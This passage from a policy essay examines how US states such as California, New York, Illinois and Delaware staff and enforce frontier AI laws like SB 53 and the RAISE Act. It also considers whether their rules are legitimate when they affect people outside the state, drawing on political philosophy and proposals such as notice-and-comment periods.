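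New York started later but may be able to grow faster. Its new office, DIGIT, announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Spangler reports that the hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who led compliance at an AI security company. He understands corporate compliance but will need colleagues who can evaluate tests for biological weapons risks.

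DIGIT is a stand-alone office supported by New York's financial regulator. It can bill large developers for its staff under the registration rules in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The regulator has built a specialized team before. It tripled its virtual currency staff over about four years and collected more than $200 million through enforcement, according to testimony at the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026).

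In November, New York Attorney General Letitia James created a separate unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical advice to the rest of her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Neither Illinois nor Delaware appears to have published how many staff it will assign to frontier AI. Illinois's emergency agency has experience with a dangerous industry from monitoring the state's nuclear power plants. Delaware's Department of Justice also prosecutes nearly all of the state's crimes, so its lawyers have many other duties. The department can have the OpenAI Foundation pay for experts to review major changes at OpenAI, but it has no such arrangement with Anthropic.

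Staff shortages are common in state AI work. StateScoop cites a survey of state technology officials in which 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. Those officials mostly manage the states' own use of AI, so the survey is only indirect evidence about regulators.

National governments are more likely to employ the specialists that states lack. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, about 30 times what California proposed for SB 53. The U.S. equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, although the June 2026 draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year.

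CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS. But neither CAISI nor the British institute can order a company to change a dangerous model. A California court can, though it would depend on the two sides' experts to explain the danger.

### Mistakes that hurt people elsewhere

A state that is too strict can harm people it never hears from. Suppose a model would help doctors prevent 10,000 deaths a year worldwide. If a California order delayed it by one month, about 830 people would die who might have lived. Californians are about 0.5% of the world's population, so only about four of the dead would be from California.

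The current statutes carry little of this risk because they do not require state approval before release. A power to shut models down, usually called a "kill switch", would carry more. CSIS found that the newer state bills no longer included this idea by June 2026. After that summer's incidents, Newsom included it in his proposals and Hochul said New York might look into it.

A state that is too lenient can do just as much damage elsewhere. If two employees in Sacramento missed a warning about an AI model in a confidential summary, and the model later helped criminals shut down hospitals, most of the patients would probably live outside California and so could not vote against the officials responsible.

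The two mistakes differ in how easily a state can correct them. It can lift a pointless restriction, although that will come too late for some patients. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied its weights. This difference is a good reason to accept some delay for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not for an ordinary medical assistant.

California has financial reasons to be both lenient and strict with AI developers. It taxes the incomes of their employees, so it would lose money if strict rules drove the developers away. But when the state wins penalties from a developer, stockholders around the world bear most of the cost. The shrinking consumer fund gives the attorney general's office another reason to seek large penalties, although the office may also have good legal reasons.

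### Sharing the work

Attorneys general already share cases, as in the 42-state investigation of OpenAI. In October 2026, Delaware joined a coalition of states that sought protections for children in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI (State of Delaware News, *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). A coalition helps a small office short of lawyers but does not supply people who can test AI models.

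Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing them this way would not require a new law. An official in Illinois might then notice that a new incident resembled one a developer had reported to New York.

Sharing could also make reporting simpler for companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) objects that a second state law on the same risks creates more friction. A single report that every state accepted would answer much of this objection.

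States could set up a joint testing office through an interstate compact, a formal agreement among states. They already lend each other firefighting equipment under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact of 1996, and the state that receives help pays the others back. The Multistate Tax Commission is a closer model because it audits companies for several states at once.

The Constitution requires Congress to consent to some compacts between states. But in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the commission without it, partly because each state kept its own powers and could leave. A testing office that only advised its member states would probably not need consent either.

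The joint office would still be short of money. If California, New York and Illinois each contributed $2.8 million a year, it would have $8.4 million, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. The states could charge developers instead, as New York does. A compact that included Texas could also give the office's inspectors access to data centers there, which California cannot get by itself.

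States can also get expertise from outside auditors without hiring it themselves. A developer can let its auditor into a data center in another state or country. But there may not be enough good auditors yet. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits in California, StateScoop reports.

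Federal technical help would improve states' knowledge the most. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets states regulate many radioactive materials if their programs meet its standards, and it trains their staff. Illinois takes part through the same agency that will receive its AI incident reports. CAISI could similarly train state officials and share its test results, and states could use their own laws to make companies fix the problems it found.

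The Trump administration is unlikely to offer this help while it opposes state AI laws. But only the federal government can give states access to classified evidence, by clearing a few officials in each state to read it. Even then, those officials would need an unclassified version of the findings to use in open court.

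## Whether local rules with global reach are legitimate

Even if a state had all the experts and money it needed, people elsewhere could still ask why its officials get to decide for them. This question of legitimacy is separate from whether a rule is lawful or whether it works.

### The right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. SB 53 could be constitutional and make models safer even if California had no right to rule anyone outside the state, and a legislature that has the right to rule can still pass a useless law.

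People have a reason to obey a legitimate authority even when they dislike a particular rule. If California's role is legitimate but flawed, then, critics should press the legislature for a better law. If it is illegitimate, they have a stronger case for asking Congress to end it.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They doubt that the consent of governments is enough to make such a body legitimate, because many governments are undemocratic and poor countries have little choice but to join. They also think it is unrealistic to require a worldwide democracy, since there is no world electorate.

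They propose a more modest standard. A global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic countries and should not persist in violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and its conduct should roughly match its stated aims. Outsiders should be able to challenge whom it answers to and to get the information they need to judge it.

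The standard is a useful test of California's power beyond its borders, even though the state is not a global institution and its legislature has ordinary democratic authority at home. SB 53 violates nobody's human rights, and the federal government has so far offered no substitute for its modest benefits. The law does worse at informing the public, because the state keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential.

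Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, a refusal that should make a buyer suspect the worst. California has a better reason to withhold details than the seller does, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The state's first anonymized summary of incidents, due in 2027, should show how much it is willing to share.

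### The objection from people without a vote

The main argument against the legitimacy of these rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom a rule affects should have a say in it.
2. State rules on frontier AI affect people all over the world.
3. Only one state's voters have a say in each rule.
4. Therefore the rules lack legitimacy.

ChatGPT has far more users than California or Delaware has voters. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week. California has about 23 million registered voters, or one for every 35 of those users, and Delaware has about 800,000, or one for every 1,000. Only about 320,000 people, or one for every 2,500 users, voted in Delaware's 2022 election for attorney general. The winner, Kathy Jennings, later negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring.

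Frazier and Thierer make a political version of this argument on behalf of other Americans in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. They complain that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York feel entitled to "impose their will on the rest of the country". They cite as evidence that these four states account for almost a quarter of the more than 1,000 AI bills under consideration nationwide. But the four states have about 23% of the population, so their share of the bills is roughly proportional. The better evidence for their complaint is that developers follow some state rules everywhere.

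In his testimony to Congress, Frazier supported the argument with history. Before the Constitution, New York charged ships a fee to pass through its waters, and people in other states had little protection against such charges. Frazier argues that the founders meant to stop large states from using their economic weight this way. At the founding, Virginia had about a fifth of the population but no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs.

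The comparison with New York's fee is imperfect, since New York was taking its neighbors' money, while SB 53 mostly burdens Californian companies. But an Ohioan who gets a worse model because of a Californian rule still cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it.

Frazier and Thierer want Congress to set a national standard. That would give people in Ohio a vote, but not users in Nairobi, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. If California's rules are illegitimate because they affect people who can't vote on them, the same objection counts against a federal statute and the European Union's AI Act.

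The objection would even count against having no rules. If California repealed SB 53, the repeal would affect the same people abroad, and they would have had no say in that either. The objection therefore cannot show that a state should leave AI alone, and it is more useful as a criticism of how states make their decisions.

### Who should count

In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of the first premise. He argued that everyone whom a decision might possibly affect should have a say in it, because nobody can tell who will actually be affected until they know the decision, which depends on who makes it. For example, a vote on whether to ban a model affects different people depending on which side wins. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2013) summarizes Goodin's view.

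Taken literally, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of a democracy.

Goodin's more recent proposal, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), is easier to imagine. He argues that voting by territory made sense when people mostly affected their neighbors. Now that they also affect people far away, he would add a higher level of government with limited powers. Everyone outside a state could vote at that level if the state's decisions affected them, while local governments would still handle local matters.

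He adds that equal votes are easiest to justify if the body handles many subjects, so that someone with little at stake in one has more at stake in another. A world assembly for AI alone would have trouble meeting that condition. It would give a programmer whose job depends on a model the same vote as someone who had never used one.

Others would give a say only to the people whom a decision coerces. *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Miglino, 2021) describes this as one of the most popular answers. This view would greatly weaken the objection to SB 53. The law threatens developers with fines but does not order users to do anything, so a user in Nairobi would have no claim to a vote. A developer in Paris might have one, though it could avoid most of the coercion by staying out of California.

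Goodin replies that even this narrower principle would extend the vote abroad, because governments apply many laws to foreigners. For example, a country may claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits its currency, wherever they do it. SB 53 illustrates his point because its text requires no connection to California.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects both principles as general rules. Someone's choice of spouse may deeply affect a rejected suitor, but the suitor should not get a vote on it. Valentini separates who should decide from whose interests the decider should consider. Californians might be entitled to make a rule and still be wrong to ignore how it affects people in Kenya.

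The marriage example is weaker when applied to governments, because people have a personal right to choose a spouse and no state has a similar right to regulate the world's AI. Valentini's point about feasibility is more convincing. There is no workable way to let every ChatGPT user in the world vote on a Californian bill, so California does not wrong them merely by failing to hold a vote, though it could read their letters.

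How much a rule affects outsiders should matter too. Warren, in the same collection, argues that a person's claim to be included grows stronger the more a decision affects fundamental interests such as security and education. On that view, the objection is weak against a duty to publish a safety framework, which changes little in most users' lives. It would be much stronger against a power to delay a lifesaving medical model.

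### What defenders of state rules can answer

Any government may set conditions on what companies sell in its territory. California does not require OpenAI to use one safety framework worldwide, and OpenAI could in principle keep separate models for separate markets. The state also has a duty to protect its residents, who would be among the victims of a catastrophe.

That answer is legally sound, but it makes the rules look more local than they are. Ryngaert (2014) argues in *Whither Territoriality* that the EU relies on territory only nominally when it sets conditions on access to its market. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this method "territorial extension", in which a local link brings a company under a law that also takes account of what the company does elsewhere.

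The EU once required airlines using its airports to pay for their emissions over a whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic. The local connection was the flight's use of an EU airport. SB 53 similarly requires a developer that offers a model to Californians to publish a framework covering the whole company. Offering the model in California gives the state a reason to be involved, but it does not by itself justify every condition the state might impose.

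Scott (2014) also notes, in *The new EU “extraterritoriality”*, that EU financial laws reaching conduct abroad usually include "safety valves" to prevent excessive claims and help governments cooperate. The airline rule had one too, which let the EU exempt incoming flights from a country with equivalent measures. California and New York can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, but they have no similar arrangement for foreign rules. They would give up little by adding one where the foreign rule was at least as strict.

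Defenders can also argue that if the states did not decide, the companies would. OpenAI's directors choose which models to release, and hardly any of ChatGPT's users can vote for those directors. Users have some influence because they can switch to another chatbot, but someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have been a customer. A legislature that answers to 23 million voters is an improvement on such a board. But the same reasoning would favor Congress over California if Congress passed a law at least as good.

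Another defense comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition fits a local school program better than a rule that developers follow everywhere. Such a rule also makes a poor experiment, because if every state gets the same model, nobody can compare California with a state unaffected by the rule. The laboratory argument works better for duties that a company can confine to one state, such as chatbot reminders for minors.

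Congress can also take this power away from the states. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws, so Ohioans had some indirect say, through their senators, in whether California could act. That say was small, because the vote came before SB 53 passed and senators had many reasons for opposing that particular ban. People outside the United States had no representative in the vote.

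### What governments owe to outsiders

Eyal Benvenisti, a professor of international law, offers a way to consider foreigners' interests without giving them a vote. He compares the modern world to a high-rise where 200 families, each standing for a country, own small apartments. A family may run its own household but should not flood the apartment below.

In an *AJIL Symposium* summary of the argument, Benvenisti (2013) describes governments as trustees of humanity as well as of their own people. They may put their own citizens first, but must consider foreigners' interests and give a voice to the people they affect. They should also accommodate foreigners when this requires no sacrifice, and perhaps make some sacrifice in a catastrophe. Benvenisti applies these duties to legislatures, executives and courts.

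Judges have given the theory some support. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, notes that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing duties to future generations in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, and no court appears to have applied the idea to an American state's AI law.

Even so, the duties Benvenisti proposes suit California's situation well. Its legislators could keep their power to decide and still consider how a bill would affect hospitals in Kenya or programmers in India. The theory also doesn't justify their seeking more power, because Benvenisti intends trusteeship to restrain powerful countries, not to license them to intervene abroad.

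### How the different kinds of rule compare

Some state rules on AI have a stronger claim to legitimacy than others. The table ranks four kinds by how openly officials make them and how easily others can challenge them. It leaves out headquarters because having a company based in the state mainly helps the state apply its laws to that company and does not produce a separate kind of rule.

| Rank | Rule | Basis of authority | Who makes it | Who can challenge it |
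|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety statute, such as SB 53 | Sales in the state | Elected legislature, after public hearings | Companies in court, voters at the polls |
| 2 | Court judgment | Harm in the state | Judge, in a case an attorney general chose to bring | Either side, on appeal |
| 3 | Delaware's corporate code | Incorporation | Legislature, usually from a draft by corporate lawyers | Stockholders and companies in court |
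| 4 | The 2025 memorandum | Charitable assets | California's attorney general and OpenAI | Mainly the two parties |

Statutes rank first because legislators debate them in public and record their votes. People from other states can send letters or testify, although legislators do not have to answer them. Californians can also repeal a statute themselves through a ballot initiative.

One official chooses whom to sue, but an independent judge decides the case. The company can contest the evidence and appeal if it loses. Outsiders, including foreign governments, can ask to file a brief. A settlement in California's case against OpenAI would remove most of these safeguards, though a judge would normally have to approve any court order in the deal.

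Delaware's corporate code also comes from an elected legislature, but a committee of the state bar association drafts most amendments, and legislators usually pass them with little debate. The committee's members know the subject and together represent both managers and stockholders, but not people whom an AI model might harm.

Delaware has a good claim to govern the companies themselves through its corporate code, because they choose to incorporate there and investors choose to buy their shares. Those choices don't amount to consent by anyone else. But outsiders keep their rights under other states' ordinary injury law, so having no say in the code harms them less than it otherwise would.

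The memorandum comes last because the public saw no draft and no judge approved the result. Attorney General Rob Bonta published the final text, but outsiders who dislike it can only ask him to act or try to persuade a court that they have standing.

One of the deal's less noticed terms concerns the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Not For Private Gain reports that the attorneys general made OpenAI's new company adopt it. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Keeping the promise to help a competitor would have worldwide effects, yet neither state held a public debate about whether it was a good idea. The group adds that the promise may not be legally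 binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Someone who cares more about whose interests officials must consider than about how they decide could reasonably rank the memorandum first. It protects a charitable purpose that covers all of humanity, and none of the other three kinds of rule makes foreigners' interests count so directly.

Outsiders cannot check whether the officials acted for humanity's benefit. For example, it is hard to see what a user in Nairobi gained from OpenAI's promise to stay in California.

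### Elections and the attorneys general

Elections let Californians remove an attorney general who bargains badly, but they also give the attorney general a reason to favor Californians. The state's attorneys general often go on to higher office. Of the three before Bonta, Jerry Brown became governor, Kamala Harris became a senator and then vice president, and Xavier Becerra is now the governor-elect. Suing a famous company or securing a promise that protects local jobs can help such a career.

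On 30 September 2026, five weeks before the election he was running in, Bonta told a business conference that scrutinizing OpenAI and Anthropic was "a top priority for our office", according to *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026). He served his subpoena on OpenAI the same day but did not sue until 13 days after the election, which suggests that winning votes was not his main reason for suing.

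Bonta probably did not need the help, since the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026) reported that he had 63.6% of the early count against the Republican Michael Gates. State officials have until 11 December to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates* notes that Gates briefly worked in the Trump administration's Justice Department. The administration opposes many state AI laws, so a victory for Gates might have led to a less aggressive policy toward OpenAI. Bonta, who signed the memorandum and brought the lawsuit, will stay in charge of both.

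The result does not show that Californians approve of the memorandum. An attorney general also handles crime, immigration, housing and lawsuits against the federal government, and each voter casts a single vote on the whole record. Bonta will also be less answerable to voters from now on because California's two-term limit bars him from running for attorney general again, though he may want a different office.

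Xavier Becerra, who won the election easily (Kuang, 2026, *California picks Xavier Becerra to replace Gavin Newsom as governor*), will become governor in January. He will be able to sign or veto any amendments to SB 53 and will oversee the emergency office that receives reports under the law, but he will not be able to order Bonta to drop the OpenAI case.

Delaware also elected an attorney general that November, for a term beginning in January. The winner inherits the office's agreement with OpenAI and its duty to protect the foundation's mission. A new attorney general could enforce the terms more strictly or hardly at all, and nobody outside Delaware could vote in that election.

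### Giving outsiders a say

States could answer much of the objection without letting foreigners vote. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting notice and comment, which American agencies already use. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone and responds to the important ones before it decides. Because New York's new AI office can write rules, it could easily invite comments from people abroad, including foreign regulators, and explain how it had weighed the effects on their countries.

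Attorneys general could do something similar before they sign an agreement with a developer. Federal antitrust law offers a model. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish any proposed settlement of a civil antitrust lawsuit it has brought, take comments for 60 days and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

A 60-day delay would have added little to the OpenAI review, which lasted more than a year. The company might have refused some terms if it had to discuss them in public, and investors might have become nervous. But Bonta and Jennings could have kept the negotiations private and published only the finished draft. Critics could then have objected to the small number of independent foundation directors before the deal closed.

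The officials should also publish their reasons, explaining which alternatives they rejected, what they thought a court would have ordered, and how they weighed the interests of people outside their states. They could leave out trade secrets and still let readers judge whether they had made a good bargain.

Comment periods favor companies, which have lawyers to write comments, while most users do not. Advocacy groups can make up for some of this. Buchanan and Keohane rely heavily on such groups to collect scattered information and turn it into criticism that officials cannot easily ignore. A state could help by translating its proposals and asking foreign consumer groups for their views.

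Finally, state rules could give way once a wider authority acts. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, along with independent evaluations and regular reviews of whether a law has worked. But if a rule has a fixed expiry date, a company may simply wait for it to end. States could instead write Bullock's compromise into their own laws, so that a duty ends only when Congress or an international agreement imposes a comparable one.

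The 2025 memorandum could include a similar clause. If Congress created an independent body with the power to stop dangerous releases, Bonta and OpenAI could let the terms on model safety lapse. The terms that protect the foundation's property should stay in force, because they enforce a promise OpenAI's founders made when they set up a charity, and no wider authority needs to renew that promise.
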